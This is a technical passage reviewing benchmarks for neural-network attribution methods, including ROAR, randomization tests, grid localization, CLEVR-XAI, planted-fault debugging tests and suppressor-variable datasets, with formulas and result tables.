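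### Retraining after deletion

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) handles unfamiliar images differently. Its test, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), deletes the pixels that an attribution method scores highest from every training and test image, then trains a new network on the altered images. If accuracy falls, the deleted pixels held information that the new network couldn't get from the remaining pixels. The researchers trained five networks for each attribution method and each share of deleted pixels, to average out chance differences.

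Guided backpropagation does badly in ROAR despite its success in ordinary deletion. Sixt and colleagues note that it and integrated gradients were equally poor in the original ROAR experiments, and worse than a random order. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports that when pixels were removed from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, accuracy didn't drop until 70% of them were gone for these two methods and a third called DeepSHAP. ROAR therefore gives yet another ranking, in which guided backpropagation, which ignores the class, fails along with the gradient-based integrated gradients.

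These failures are hard to interpret because ROAR measures what a new network can learn from the remaining data, which is closer to informational use than to functional use. Suppose two inputs are identical and the original network uses only the first. Deleting the first would ruin that network's predictions, but a retrained network would use the second and be just as accurate. According to the benchmark's description, accuracy may not fall until all the redundant features are removed.

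The shape of the holes can also reveal what the image shows. If a method deletes the outline of a bird from every picture of a bird, a new network can learn to recognise bird-shaped holes. This could explain why a map that traces outlines does worse than a random order of deletion, which leaves no meaningful shape.

ROAR also favours smooth maps. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the researchers suspected this when Grad-CAM slightly outperformed their own method, and the difference disappeared after they smoothed their maps. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias towards blurry maps in both ROAR and ROAD, a related test that avoids retraining. Since noise helps a map in the randomization test but hurts it in ROAR, a method could change its rank in both just by blurring its output, which adds no information about the network.

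### Ties and disagreements

Two maps can highlight different features and still get the same deletion score. For example, $f = \max(0, x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ outputs 1 at $(1, 1)$, and setting either input to zero reduces the output to zero. A map that assigns all the attribution to $x_1$ therefore gets the same score as one that assigns it all to $x_2$, and neither shows that the network needs both inputs.

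Something similar happens on real networks. In experiments by Schulz and colleagues on VGG-16, SmoothGrad and PatternAttribution differed by only 0.002 in the removal test. But SmoothGrad's maps change when the weights in the upper layers are randomized, while PatternAttribution's maps hardly change.

Newer studies combine the tests. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (Afifi, 2026) examined neural networks that plan delivery routes and found that, for one type of network, three attribution methods gave different explanations for the choice of next stop. The gradient assigned about 60% of the attribution to vehicle capacity and customer demand, integrated gradients assigned more than 40% to delivery time windows, and DeepLIFT assigned the largest share to features describing the state of the route so far.

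Afifi deletes the top-scored stop and counts how often the network changes its decision, then repeats this on a copy with random weights. If the two rates are about equal, the attribution method fails the test. This ties the randomization test to the network's behaviour and avoids SSIM. But the ratio of the two rates also depends on how easily the random copy's decision changes. If the random copy switches decisions whenever any stop is deleted, a good attribution method could fail for reasons unrelated to its scores.

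### What the tests can establish

Binder and colleagues accept that a map should change when the network's weights change. But they argue that researchers should use the randomization test only to check whether a method responds at all, not to rank the methods that do. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* likewise presents the test as a condition that any explanation method, even a naive one, should meet. However, *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation measures, lists the test under fidelity and describes it as a similarity score.

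The test is of little use if any change in the map counts as a pass, since Hedström and colleagues conclude that every method they tested passes by that standard, including guided backpropagation and the z⁺-rule. A stricter test is to randomise a single layer, confirm that the class scores have really changed, and then check whether the map has changed in more than its overall strength or sign. Guided backpropagation fails this test for the last layer of VGG-16. This rules out its maps as explanations of how the last layer distinguishes between classes, though they might still show what the lower layers detected.

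Passing is much weaker evidence, since a map of random numbers also passes. Deletion can provide some of the missing evidence, because a random map does badly on it. If replacing the highlighted patches lowers the score far more than replacing random ones, across several kinds of replacement, the network uses something in those patches. This doesn't show that the patches contain evidence for the class, since maps can also score well on deletion by marking suppressors.

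## Test images in which the used regions are known

Nobody knows the correct attribution map for an ordinary trained network, so randomization and deletion can only test maps indirectly. Some researchers have built images, networks or training sets for which they know at least part of the correct map. For example, if a region of an image has no connection to a class score, any relevance a map assigns to that region is a mistake.

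### Grids with disconnected cells

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, started from an existing test called the grid pointing game. It joins four photographs of different classes into a 2 × 2 grid and asks a method to explain one of the classes. Write $A^+(p)$ for the positive part of pixel $p$'s score. The result for cell $i$ is

$$L_i = \frac{\sum_{p \in \text{cell } i} A^+(p)}{\sum_{\text{all } p} A^+(p)}.$$

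A map with all its positive scores in the right cell gets 1, and a uniform map gets 0.25.

The network pools evidence from all locations, so every cell can affect every class, and the grid alone doesn't show which cells the network used. If two cells show different breeds of dog, the fur in one can raise the score for the other breed, and a map that marks both dogs may be right.

Rao and colleagues therefore changed the network. In their DiFull setting, each photograph passes through the convolutional layers separately and has its own classification head, so no pixel in one photograph can affect another's class score. A milder setting, DiPart, also gives each photograph its own head but lets the convolutions cross the borders, so pixels near a border can still affect the neighbouring photograph's score. In both settings the bottom-right photograph has the same class as the top-left one, so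 a method that marks anything typical of the class, whether or not it is connected to the score, will mark both.

On VGG-11 and ResNet-18, the gradient, gradient × input, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did almost perfectly on DiFull. The gradient with respect to a disconnected cell is zero, so these methods give that cell a score of zero. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023), an extended study on larger networks, found the same for LRP.

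Grad-CAM did mark the disconnected photograph of the same class. Suppose one channel of the last convolutional layer has an activation of 4 in both cells, with a gradient of 1 in the connected cell and 0 in the other. Gradient × activation gives $(4, 0)$. Grad-CAM first averages the gradient over both cells, which gives 0.5, and then multiplies each activation by that average, which gives $(2, 2)$. The averaging removes the information about which cell is connected.

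Near-perfect results on DiFull are easy for a backward method to achieve. Guided backpropagation achieves them even though its maps hardly depend on the class, because a backward pass through the network's own connections can't reach a disconnected cell. DiFull also doesn't test regions that have no effect because their contributions cancel, like the input that guided backpropagation marked in an earlier example. The z⁺-rule marks such inputs too. In a network with one hidden unit for each term of $x_A + x_B - x_B$ and the inputs $x_A = 1$ and $x_B = 3$, the z-rule gives the scores $(1, 0)$. The z⁺-rule drops the negative term and gives $(0.25, 0.75)$, so three quarters of the relevance goes to $x_B$, which has no functional use. Rao and colleagues note more generally that one could rebuild a DiFull network, without changing what it computes, so that LRP relevance reached the disconnected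 cells.

### The layer and the amount of blur

On the ordinary grid, where all cells are connected, the gradient-based methods did badly when computed at the input. Their positive scores were almost as likely to fall outside the right cell as inside it. Grad-CAM did much better, but people normally compute it at the last convolutional layer, so it explains only the layers after that one.

To compare the methods fairly, Rao and colleagues computed all of them at the input, a middle layer and the last convolutional layer. At the last layer, gradient × input and integrated gradients located the right cell about as well as Grad-CAM. At early layers, Grad-CAM did badly too. Much of Grad-CAM's apparent advantage had come from having fewer layers to explain.

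LRP was the exception in the extended study, scoring high at every layer. Its main configuration used the ε-rule in the dense layers, the z⁺-rule in most convolutional layers and a rule for bounded pixel values in the first layer. Rao and colleagues suggest that the z⁺-rule does well partly because the test counts only positive attributions. They also found that LRP's results depend heavily on the rules, their parameters and the network architecture.

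The grid test also suits this combination of rules because choosing one cell out of four requires only that the dense layers rescale the map from place to place. The convergence results showed that they can do this, but that the detail within each place hardly depends on the class. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that their tests can't judge the scores inside the right cell.

Blurring the maps helped the gradient-based methods a lot. Suppose the scores in the correct cell are 5, −3, 4 and −2, and those in another cell are 4, −5, 3 and −3. The positive scores sum to 9 and 7, so the correct cell's share of the positive total is only 0.56. If we first average the signed scores over each cell, only the correct cell stays positive, and its share is 1.

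On VGG-11, Rao and colleagues smoothed integrated gradients at the input with a Gaussian kernel 257 pixels wide and got better localization than with Grad-CAM at the last layer. The grid is 448 pixels wide, so the kernel is wider than a cell. The blurred map can show which photograph mattered, but it gives very little information about where in the photograph the evidence was. On DiFull, the blur made localization slightly worse because it spread attribution scores across the borders between cells.

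Smoothing improved gradient × input on VGG-11 but not on ResNet-18. Rao and colleagues suspected that batch normalization was the cause, because it centres activations around zero and so makes the signs of the contributions nearly random. When they tested a VGG-11 with batch normalization, smoothing again did not systematically improve the attributions.

### Questions about synthetic scenes

*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) describes a benchmark in which a question determines which part of an image matters. The benchmark has 10,000 generated scenes, each with three to ten coloured shapes on a grey floor. It includes 39,761 simple questions, such as what material the only small cyan sphere is made of, and 100,000 complex ones that involve counting or relations between objects. For simple questions, the correct region is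 the object that the question names.

They trained a relation network, which compares pairs of image locations given the question. It answered 98.2% of the simple questions correctly. They then scored the maps for the network's correct answers in two ways. *Mass accuracy* is the share of the total relevance that lies on the correct object. If that object contains K pixels, *rank accuracy* is the share of the K highest-scored pixels that lie on it.

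| Method | Mass, named object | Rank, named object | Mass, all objects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| z⁺-rule, special rule for the input layer | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| z⁺-rule in every layer | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| Gradient × input | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.56 |
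| DeconvNet | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.32 |

The z⁺-rule ranked first, and the order of the methods was largely the same on complex questions. The ε-rule did very badly when used in every layer. Arras and colleagues point out that their results contradict those of the randomization test and ROAR, both of which guided backpropagation had failed.

The gaps between methods depend partly on object size. For large objects, mass accuracy rose to 0.82 for the gradient and 0.91 for the best LRP version, narrowing the gap between them from 0.36 to 0.09.

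Arras and colleagues also tuned each method on the benchmark itself, including how it combined the scores of the three colour channels. For mass accuracy, squaring the scores generally worked best. Squaring discards signs and favours concentrated maps. If an object pixel scores 3 and three background pixels score 1 each, the object's share is 50% before squaring and 75% after.

The choice of baseline mattered even more for integrated gradients. With a black image as the baseline, both accuracies were only 0.27. The best baseline was a uniform grey close to the colour of the floor. Integrated gradients multiplies gradients by the difference between the image and the baseline, so with this grey the floor gets almost no relevance, whether or not the network uses it. This probably explains much of the method's score of 0.97 for placing relevance on objects.

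*Benchmarking neural network explanations*, a note from the Berlin research institute BIFOLD, quotes Samek as "extremely happy" that LRP did so well. An inventor of LRP helped design this benchmark, as with the deletion test, so the choices about tuning and scoring deserve scrutiny.

### Whether the network looks only at the named object

The benchmark assumes that a network relies mainly on the named object when it answers correctly. The scenes make this plausible because the floor is uninformative and the objects appear at random positions. As an exception, Arras and colleagues mention that an object's shadow can reveal its shape.

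To check the assumption, Arras and colleagues looked at questions about colour, whose answers can only come from the named object. They found that the accuracies of the best three methods rose by at most 0.02 on these questions, and concluded that the network mainly uses the named object for the other questions too. This reasoning is circular because it uses the attribution methods to confirm the standard for judging them. A direct check would be to change the named object and the other objects in turn and count how often the answer changes.

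Even when a question is about one object's colour, the network may use other objects to answer it. To find the only small sphere, for example, it has to rule out the rest. If someone changed a nearby cube into a second small sphere, the answer could change, so some relevance on the cube might be correct. CLEVR-XAI specifies where the answer is in the scene but, unlike DiFull, doesn't control what can affect the network's output.

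### The same map for a wrong answer

Arras and colleagues also took their results as evidence against the claim that z⁺ maps ignore the upper layers, at least in a 12-layer network. To test this, Sixt and Landgraf trained their own relation network, which reached 93.47% accuracy on the original questions, close to the 93.3% of Arras and colleagues. For 1,000 cases, they compared the z⁺ map for the correct answer with two others. One was for a wrong answer from the same category, such as "cube" in place of "sphere", and the other was for the correct answer to a different question about the same image.

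The map for the wrong answer looked the same as the original, while the map for the other question highlighted a different region. Sixt and Landgraf scaled the maps from 0 to 1 and found that changing the question produced about ten times as many pixels with a difference close to 1 as changing the answer did.

This is because the network's convolutional layers produce an 8 × 8 grid of features, and the network then attaches a summary of the question to each of the 64 × 64 pairs of grid locations. A new question therefore changes the activations just above the convolutional layers, which changes the factors that the z⁺-rule uses in the backward pass. A new answer changes only the starting score, which the later steps of the backward pass erase.

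So both groups' measurements can be right. The z⁺-rule finds the object mentioned in the question, but its map doesn't show why the network chose one answer over another. Sixt and Landgraf warn that changing the final layers so that the network answers "sphere" instead of "cube" would not change the map.

The benchmark can't detect this failure because it only tests explanations of the answer the network gives. It is also partly legitimate for the maps to be identical, since the evidence for "sphere" and the evidence for "cube" are on the same object. A harder test would use questions whose possible answers depend on different objects. Another would use a network that receives the question only in its last layers. If the convergence account is correct, z⁺ maps for that network would not change with the question either.

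### Networks with planted faults

A researcher can also create a fault on purpose and see whether the maps reveal it. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) did this with four faults. Their main network distinguished birds from dogs and had five convolutional and three dense layers.

In one experiment, every bird in the training images was in front of a sky and every dog was in front of a bamboo forest. The trained network was 97% accurate on pictures of sky and bamboo with no animals in them, so it had learned to use the background. An ideal attribution mask would therefore give all the relevance to the background. The similarity (SSIM) between this mask and each method's maps was 0.62 for the gradient, 0.65 for the ε-rule, 0.58 for guided backpropagation, 0.44 for PatternAttribution and below 0.08 for two variants of SmoothGrad.

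Every method scored between 0.78 and 0.98 against a second mask, which was weighted by the method's own map of the background without an animal. VarGrad scored highest, although it was one of the two variants that had almost no similarity to the ideal mask. This comparison mostly measures whether a method's map of the background stays the same when an animal is added.

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps can reveal this fault. Their evidence would be stronger if they had also mapped the same pictures for a network that had not learned the shortcut. Clark and colleagues made that comparison with watermarks, and the methods highlighted the watermark whether or not the network had learned to use it. Their study also included an edge-detection filter that doesn't depend on the network, a control that Adebayo and colleagues lack. The ideal mask may also be wrong, because a network that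 can classify the background alone may still use the animal when one is present.

In another experiment, Adebayo and colleagues flipped 10% of the training labels. For each mislabeled picture, they compared the map from this network with the map from one trained on the correct label. The SSIM was between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method, so the wrong label was hard to detect from the maps. But the network got 6.8% of its training examples wrong. If that error was measured against the flipped labels, the network may have failed to learn up to two thirds of them, and similar maps would then be accurate for those pictures.

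Adebayo and colleagues repeated the randomization test on VGG-16, this time to simulate a software bug that resets trained weights. As in the earlier tests, the maps from guided backpropagation, the pattern methods and several other modified backward methods did not change when the upper layers lost their trained weights, so an engineer who relied on any of them would miss the bug.

**Unfamiliar inputs.** They also gave pictures of clothes to networks trained on handwritten digits, on birds and dogs, or on ImageNet, and compared the maps with those from a network trained on clothes. Guided backpropagation's maps had an SSIM of at least 0.80 in all three cases. For the gradient, the SSIM was between 0.57 and 0.70, but the rank correlation of the pixel scores was very close to zero. Two maps can therefore look alike to a person even when their rankings of the pixels are almost unrelated.

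Adebayo and colleagues asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling a dog-breed classifier. The participants saw photographs, predictions and attribution maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the classifier for sale.

| Map | Median, normal network | Median, misleading background | Median, wrong labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | 4 | 2 | 1 |
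| SmoothGrad | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients | 3 | 3 | 1 |

With the misleading background, most participants said the map didn't highlight the part of the image they expected, but some recommended the network anyway. With integrated gradients, the median recommendation was the same as for the normal network. Participants rejected the other faulty networks more firmly, mainly because they could see that the predicted breeds were wrong. The maps might matter more in a task where users can't check the answers. The study didn't include guided backpropagation, LRP or the pattern methods.

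### A ranking of rules from 2026

*Playing the Network Backward* compares propagation rules by the share of relevance that falls within an object's pixel-accurate outline. It also introduces a sharper version of the αβ-rule, which raises the size of each contribution to the power $1/\tau$ before dividing the relevance among them. Contributions of 3 and 1 get 75% and 25% of the relevance at τ = 1, but 90% and 10% at τ = 0.5.

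The table shows results on 565 ImageNet photographs for ViT-B/16, an image network built from attention layers. AttnLRP is a version of LRP for such networks. The deletion column gives the area under the curve as the first 20% of pixels change, and lower is better.

| Method | Share of relevance on the object | Deletion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | 0.411 | 8.08 |
| αβ-rule, α = 2, β = 1 | 0.509 | 6.97 |
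| γ-rule, γ = 2 | 0.644 | 6.64 |
| AttnLRP | 0.644 | 6.43 |
| Sharpened αβ-rule, τ = 0.4 | 0.711 | 7.48 |

The highest-scoring version also reduces attention to parts of the image that are sensitive to noise. Sharpened rules also scored highest on convolutional networks, with 0.685 on VGG-16 compared with 0.613 for the ε-rule, and 0.719 on ResNet-50 compared with 0.711 for the γ-rule.

The sharpened rule puts the most relevance on the object but does worse on deletion than every other LRP rule in the table. According to the paper, sharper maps can leave out evidence the network used outside the object, so a map can match the object's outline without being faithful to the network. Unlike DiFull, these photographs do not fix which regions the network can use. On the network that Adebayo and colleagues trained with sky and bamboo backgrounds, a map that marked only the animal would get a perfect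 localization score and hide the network's reliance on the background.

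## Benchmarks with inputs that only cancel noise

A network may use background pixels to subtract noise from an object, but the object's outline does not show whether it does. To test how attribution methods treat such pixels, called suppressors, some researchers generate images from a formula, so they know exactly which pixels are suppressors and which are associated with the class. A map scores lower if it highlights a suppressor.

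### Blobs on a small grid

Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, generated images of 8 × 8 pixels as

$$x = \lambda_1\, a\, y + \lambda_2\, d\, \rho + \lambda_3\, \eta.$$

The class label $y$ is 1 or −1, $\rho$ is the random strength of a distractor, and $\eta$ is noise over the whole image. The signal pattern $a$ has a blob in the upper left corner and another in the lower left. The distractor pattern $d$ has blobs in the upper left and upper right. The upper right corner therefore contains no information about the class. But it shows how strong the distractor is, so a classifier can use it to cancel the distractor in the upper left.

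The researchers varied the signal's share, $\lambda_1$, from 0 to 0.08 and made 100 datasets of 1,000 images at each level. For the backward methods, they trained a single-layer network, on which DeconvNet and guided backpropagation both reduce to the gradient. The other backward methods were PatternNet, PatternAttribution, deep Taylor decomposition, and LRP with the z-rule and the αβ-rule (α = 2, β = 1).

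The main measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen pixel associated with the class has a larger absolute score than a randomly chosen pixel that isn't. Random scores would give 0.5. A second measure sets a threshold that at least 90% of the unassociated pixels fall below, then calculates the share of pixels above it that are associated with the class. It is meant to avoid penalizing a map for leaving out associated pixels, since the classifier may not use all of them.

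| Method | AUROC with a signal ($\lambda_1$ = 0.04 and 0.08) |
| --- | --- |
| Pattern, FIRM, PatternNet, PatternAttribution | highest, nearly perfect at 0.08 |
| Correlation with the model's output | next best, more variable |
| LRP, deep Taylor decomposition, SHAP (approximate Shapley values) | moderate |
| LIME, permutation | levels off near 0.6 |

With no signal, every method performed at chance. At $\lambda_1$ = 0.08 the classifiers were almost always right, so poor classifiers did not cause the errors in the maps. In the example maps, LRP gave the upper right corner much more importance than the lower left, although only the lower left contains signal.

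The patterns succeed largely because of how a correct map is defined. In these data, the covariance of each pixel with the label is $\lambda_1 a$, so the pattern estimates the correct map itself. Computing that covariance directly, without training a classifier, would work about as well.

LRP's result also depends on how the researchers combined maps. For each method that explains single images, they averaged the absolute scores over many images, which keeps the distractor in a z-rule map, as in the two-input example. But LRP also did only moderately well, and worse than the gradient, on single images, which are what users normally look at.

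### Tetrominoes on noisy backgrounds

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, extended the test to non-linear tasks. Their images are 64 × 64 pixels and contain tetrominoes, shapes made of four square blocks. There are four tasks:

- **Linear:** one class has a T near the top left, and the other has an L near the bottom right. Pixels in both places count as correct, because a missing T is as informative as an L.
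- **Multiplicative:** the shapes are in the same places, but they scale the background instead of adding to it.
- **Moving:** the T or L can appear anywhere, in any of four rotations.
- **XOR:** every image contains both shapes, each added or subtracted. The class depends on whether the two have the same sign.

The background is white noise, in which each pixel varies independently; correlated noise, in which blurring makes nearby pixels similar; or a grey photograph. On correlated noise, a pixel just outside a shape gives information about the noise under the shape, so it can act as a suppressor.

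The researchers trained a linear classifier, a four-layer dense network and a convolutional network. They compared 16 attribution methods with two edge filters, Sobel and Laplace, which have no access to the network.

The accuracies suggest that the classifiers did use the correlated background. In the linear task, the linear classifier's accuracy rose from 89.7% on white noise to 100% on correlated noise, even though the researchers had reduced the signal strength from 0.03 to 0.02. A classifier that subtracts nearby background pixels from the shape would improve in this way.

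In most cases, the maps were worse on correlated noise. The change was clearest in the moving task, where a smaller share of the importance fell on the shape. In the moving and XOR tasks with correlated noise, the Laplace filter beat nearly every attribution method. These tasks are easy for an edge detector because the shapes have fairly sharp edges and the blurred background has none.

Clark and colleagues attribute the worse maps to suppressors, but they also varied the signal strength, choosing it separately for each background so that the networks would be accurate enough. In the multiplicative task it was 0.64 on white noise and 0.04 on correlated noise, and in the moving task it was 0.575 and 0.375, respectively. Only the XOR task used the same strength, 0.1, on both backgrounds.

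A later experiment avoids this problem by keeping the signal strength fixed in an XOR task while gradually replacing white noise with correlated noise. The maps from every method became worse except those from PatternLocal, a method described below, whose developers ran the experiment. This is better evidence that the correlation itself makes the maps worse.

One of the measures also barely penalises maps for marking suppressors. It is 1 minus the distance a map's importance would have to move to match the shape, as a fraction of the image's diagonal. A copy of the shape that is five pixels out of place still scores 0.94. The background pixels nearest the shape are the most useful for cancelling noise, so marking them hardly lowers the score. The share of importance that falls on the shape is a stricter measure.

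PatternNet and PatternAttribution did well on the linear task and best of all on XOR, where the shapes never move. The XOR result is for the dense network only, because the convolutional one was hard to train in the software these methods required. Both methods did worse when the shapes moved, as expected of methods with a single active pattern per neuron.

### What counts as correct in the XOR task

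Clark and colleagues say that their answer key matches the association requirement for the three tasks with fixed shapes, but the key for XOR does not. In XOR, a pixel in the T is brighter than the background in half the images of each class, so on its own it is independent of the class, like one of the two coin flips in the earlier example. If the requirement were applied strictly, no pixels would count as correct.

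Elsewhere, the paper also accepts features that are related to the class "by construction", which covers this case. This is sensible, since nobody can solve the task without looking at the shapes, but it makes the benchmark's standard broader than an association between one pixel and the class.

The answer key is also the same for every network. In the moving task, maps of the convolutional network scored much better than maps of the dense network, and the researchers warn that networks with similar accuracy can have very different explanations. The two networks may actually use different pixels. A convolutional network can apply the same shape detector everywhere, while a dense network has to learn the shape separately at each position and may rely on different clues. A low score could therefore mean that the map is poor, or that it is an accurate map of a network that uses the background.

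### PatternLocal

PatternLocal, introduced in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, applies the linear pattern to one image at a time:

1. Fit a linear stand-in for the network near the image $x_*$. LIME, a related method called KernelSHAP, or the gradient can supply its weights, $w$.
2. Give each training image a weight that is larger the closer it is to $x_*$.
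3. Compute the stand-in's output, $\tilde y = w \cdot x$, for these images.
4. Score each pixel by its weighted covariance with that output:

$$a = \frac{\mathrm{cov}_*(x, \tilde y)}{\mathrm{var}_*(\tilde y) + \lambda}.$$

The star marks a calculation that uses the weights from step 2, and $\lambda$ is a small constant that shrinks the scores.

The developers illustrate this with three inputs, $x_1 = s_1 + d$, $x_2 = s_2 - d$ and $x_3 = d$. The class is the sign of $s_1 s_2$, and the network can recover that product by computing $(x_1 - x_3)(x_2 + x_3)$. Let $s_1 = 2$, $s_2 = 1$ and $d = 3$. The gradient of the product is then $(1, 2, 1)$, which gives the suppressor $x_3$ the same weight as $x_1$. The stand-in's output is

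$$x_1 + 2x_2 + x_3 = s_1 + 2s_2,$$

because the noise cancels. If $s_1$, $s_2$ and $d$ are uncorrelated and the signals have a variance of 1, the covariances are $(1, 2, 0)$. Dividing by the output's variance of 5 gives scores of $(0.2, 0.4, 0)$ when $\lambda$ is zero.

PatternLocal replaces weights only once, at the input, after the stand-in has summarised the whole network, whereas PatternNet replaces the weights of every neuron. In the two-layer version of $x_1 - x_2$ on which PatternAttribution failed, the stand-in's weights are $(1, -1)$. Converting them with the covariance of the full dataset gives the correct pattern, $(1, 0)$.

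Like other patterns, though, PatternLocal can still highlight an input that the network ignores.

### How large the neighbourhood should be

The developers claim that the suppressor's score is zero for any neighbourhood that is the same in all directions. Their proof assumes that the signals and noise remain uncorrelated inside the neighbourhood, but selecting images close to $x_*$ makes the two correlated.

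The two-input model $x_1 - x_2$, with $x_1 = y + \varepsilon$ and $x_2 = \varepsilon$, shows how much this matters. Let $y$ and $\varepsilon$ be independent Gaussian variables with a variance of 1, and let the weight of each training example fall off as a Gaussian of width $h$. With $\lambda = 0$, PatternLocal's scores are

$$a = \left(\frac{h^2 + 1}{h^2 + 2},\; \frac{-1}{h^2 + 2}\right).$$

| Width $h$ | Score of $x_1$ | Score of the suppressor |
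| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.99 | −0.01 |
| 3 | 0.91 | −0.09 |
| 1 | 0.67 | −0.33 |
| close to 0 | 0.50 | −0.50 |

As the neighbourhood shrinks, the scores return to the direction of the weights, because the examples inside a very small round neighbourhood vary about equally in every direction and no longer show that $x_1$ and $x_2$ share noise.

No single linear model describes a non-linear network over a wide neighbourhood. In the XOR task, a linear fit to the whole dataset would find almost nothing. PatternLocal can use a narrow neighbourhood to fit the stand-in and a wider one to estimate the covariance, but the user has to choose both sizes.

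### PatternLocal's results and cost

PatternLocal's developers found that it clearly beat the other attribution methods on the tetromino images in the XOR and moving tasks. However, the edge filters did as well or better when the moving shapes were on correlated noise.

They also used brain scans with artificial lesions, which a convolutional network had to classify as round or irregular. To make the calculation manageable, PatternLocal and LIME scored patches of similar neighbouring pixels instead of single pixels. The table gives two kinds of error, so lower is better. The first is how far the importance would have to move to match the lesions, and the second is the share of importance outside them. The last two columns count only the parts of each map that score above 0.9 out of a maximum of 1.

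| Method | Distance, whole map | Share outside, whole map | Distance, top scores | Share outside, top scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 0.969 | 0.102 | 0.827 |
| LIME | 0.171 | 0.971 | 0.196 | 0.976 |
| Gradient | 0.124 | 0.933 | 0.171 | 0.804 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.124 | 0.933 | 0.167 | 0.803 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.101 | 0.894 | 0.166 | 0.538 |
| Laplace filter | 0.131 | 0.956 | 0.185 | 1.000 |

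On whole maps, PatternLocal hardly improved on LIME and did worse than the Laplace filter. On the top scores, it was much better than LIME and had the shortest distance of all. But 83% of its top-scored importance was outside the lesions, compared with 54% for integrated gradients, whose results varied greatly between images. That high share is partly due to the patches, since a patch that contains a small lesion also contains healthy tissue.

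The tuning favoured PatternLocal too. For each task and signal strength, the developers searched for the settings that brought each method's maps closest to the known answer on validation images. PatternLocal had four settings to adjust and LIME had one, while the gradient and guided backpropagation had none. Users can't tune a method this way on real scans, where the answer is unknown. Clark and colleagues reject this kind of tuning for their own tests for the same reason in their 2026 paper on watermarks, although Haufe is an author of both papers.

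Each search took 12 to 24 hours on 12 processor cores. To explain an image, PatternLocal also needs similar training images, which may be unavailable if the data are private. The images must be roughly aligned so that a given pixel corresponds to the same thing in each, which is usually true of brain scans but not of holiday photographs. The developers also tested the method on scalp recordings of people imagining movements and found the explanations physiologically plausible. This is weaker evidence because nobody knows which features the network used.

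### Brightness as a rival explanation

The watermark experiment by Clark and colleagues (2026) gives a reason to doubt that suppression causes most false positives in photographs. Learning to subtract the watermark could help only the networks trained with it equally often on cats and dogs, where it was uninformative. If suppression were the main cause, the attribution methods should have assigned the watermark more importance in those networks than in networks trained without it. All five methods assigned it less.

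The researchers then reversed the colour code, so that 1 meant dark and 0 meant bright, and retrained the networks. The pictures and accuracies were essentially unchanged. But the ε-rule and a gradient-based version of SHAP now gave a watermarked area less importance than the same area without the watermark, instead of more.

Multiplying by the input can cause such a reversal. Suppose a bright pixel has the value 0.9 and a weight of 1. In the reversed code its value is 0.1, and an equivalent network has a weight of −1 and a larger bias. Gradient × input gives 0.9 in the first case and −0.1 in the second, although the two networks compute the same function. Multiplying by the input can't fully explain the reversal, though, because the αβ-rule also depends on the input's values and still gave the watermark more importance.

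A second experiment changed the brightness of whole photographs of animals and vehicles. In one dataset, half the animals were darker and half the vehicles were brighter, so brightness was a clue to the class. Networks trained on it had an AUROC of 0.97 on similar images but only 0.64 when brightness no longer predicted the class. Four of the five methods gave more importance to lightness in brighter images and less in darker ones, whether or not the network had learned to use brightness. The scores from the fifth, DeconvNet, changed only in networks for which brightness had been a clue, and they rose for both darker and brighter images.

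These results change how to read the tetromino benchmark. Blurring noise creates large bright and dark areas, and a method that multiplies by the input will tend to mark them even if the network isn't using them to cancel noise. Attribution methods can also fail without suppressors. Amoukou and Brunel (2025) found in *Regional Explanations* that local Shapley values and LIME can't reliably identify the important features even when all the features are independent, so that none carries information about the noise in another.

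The high scores in the watermark results may still be correct in the functional sense. The networks trained without watermarks had an AUROC of 0.90 on ordinary images and 0.85 when most of the dog images and few of the cat images had a watermark, so the watermark changed their outputs. A direct test would add the watermark to one image at a time and compare the change in the class score with the watermark's share of the importance.

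### Scoring both kinds of use

The same problem affects every benchmark in this section. In the 8 × 8 images, a map that highlights the upper right corner correctly shows what the network uses but gets a lower score for it. Wilming and colleagues accept that such a map can help with debugging, but they worry about what people will conclude from it. For example, a doctor who sees a high score for a variable known to be unrelated to the disease might distrust a good model.

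A benchmark could score both kinds of use with two answer keys. It would need four kinds of input, and a linear model with the output $x_1 - x_2$ can illustrate them.

| Input | Weight | Functional use | Informational use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $x_1 = y + \varepsilon$ | 1 | yes | yes |
| $x_2 = \varepsilon$ | −1 | yes | no |
| $x_3 = y$ | 0 | no | yes |
| $x_4$ = unrelated noise | 0 | no | no |

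The gradient is $(1, -1, 0, 0)$ and fits the functional key perfectly. The pattern is $(1, 0, 1, 0)$ and fits the informational key perfectly. Each method appears to make two mistakes if it is scored only against the other key. Wilming and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches by keeping only features that both select. Here that leaves $x_1$, the same feature that weight × pattern selects. But a benchmark that used only this combined key would again hide why each method makes mistakes.

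For a deep network, the functional key would have to come from how the network is built or from changing its inputs and measuring the output. The informational key would have to include features that are informative only together, as in XOR. The informative regions should also be no brighter or sharper than the rest of the image, so that an edge filter can't outscore the attribution methods.

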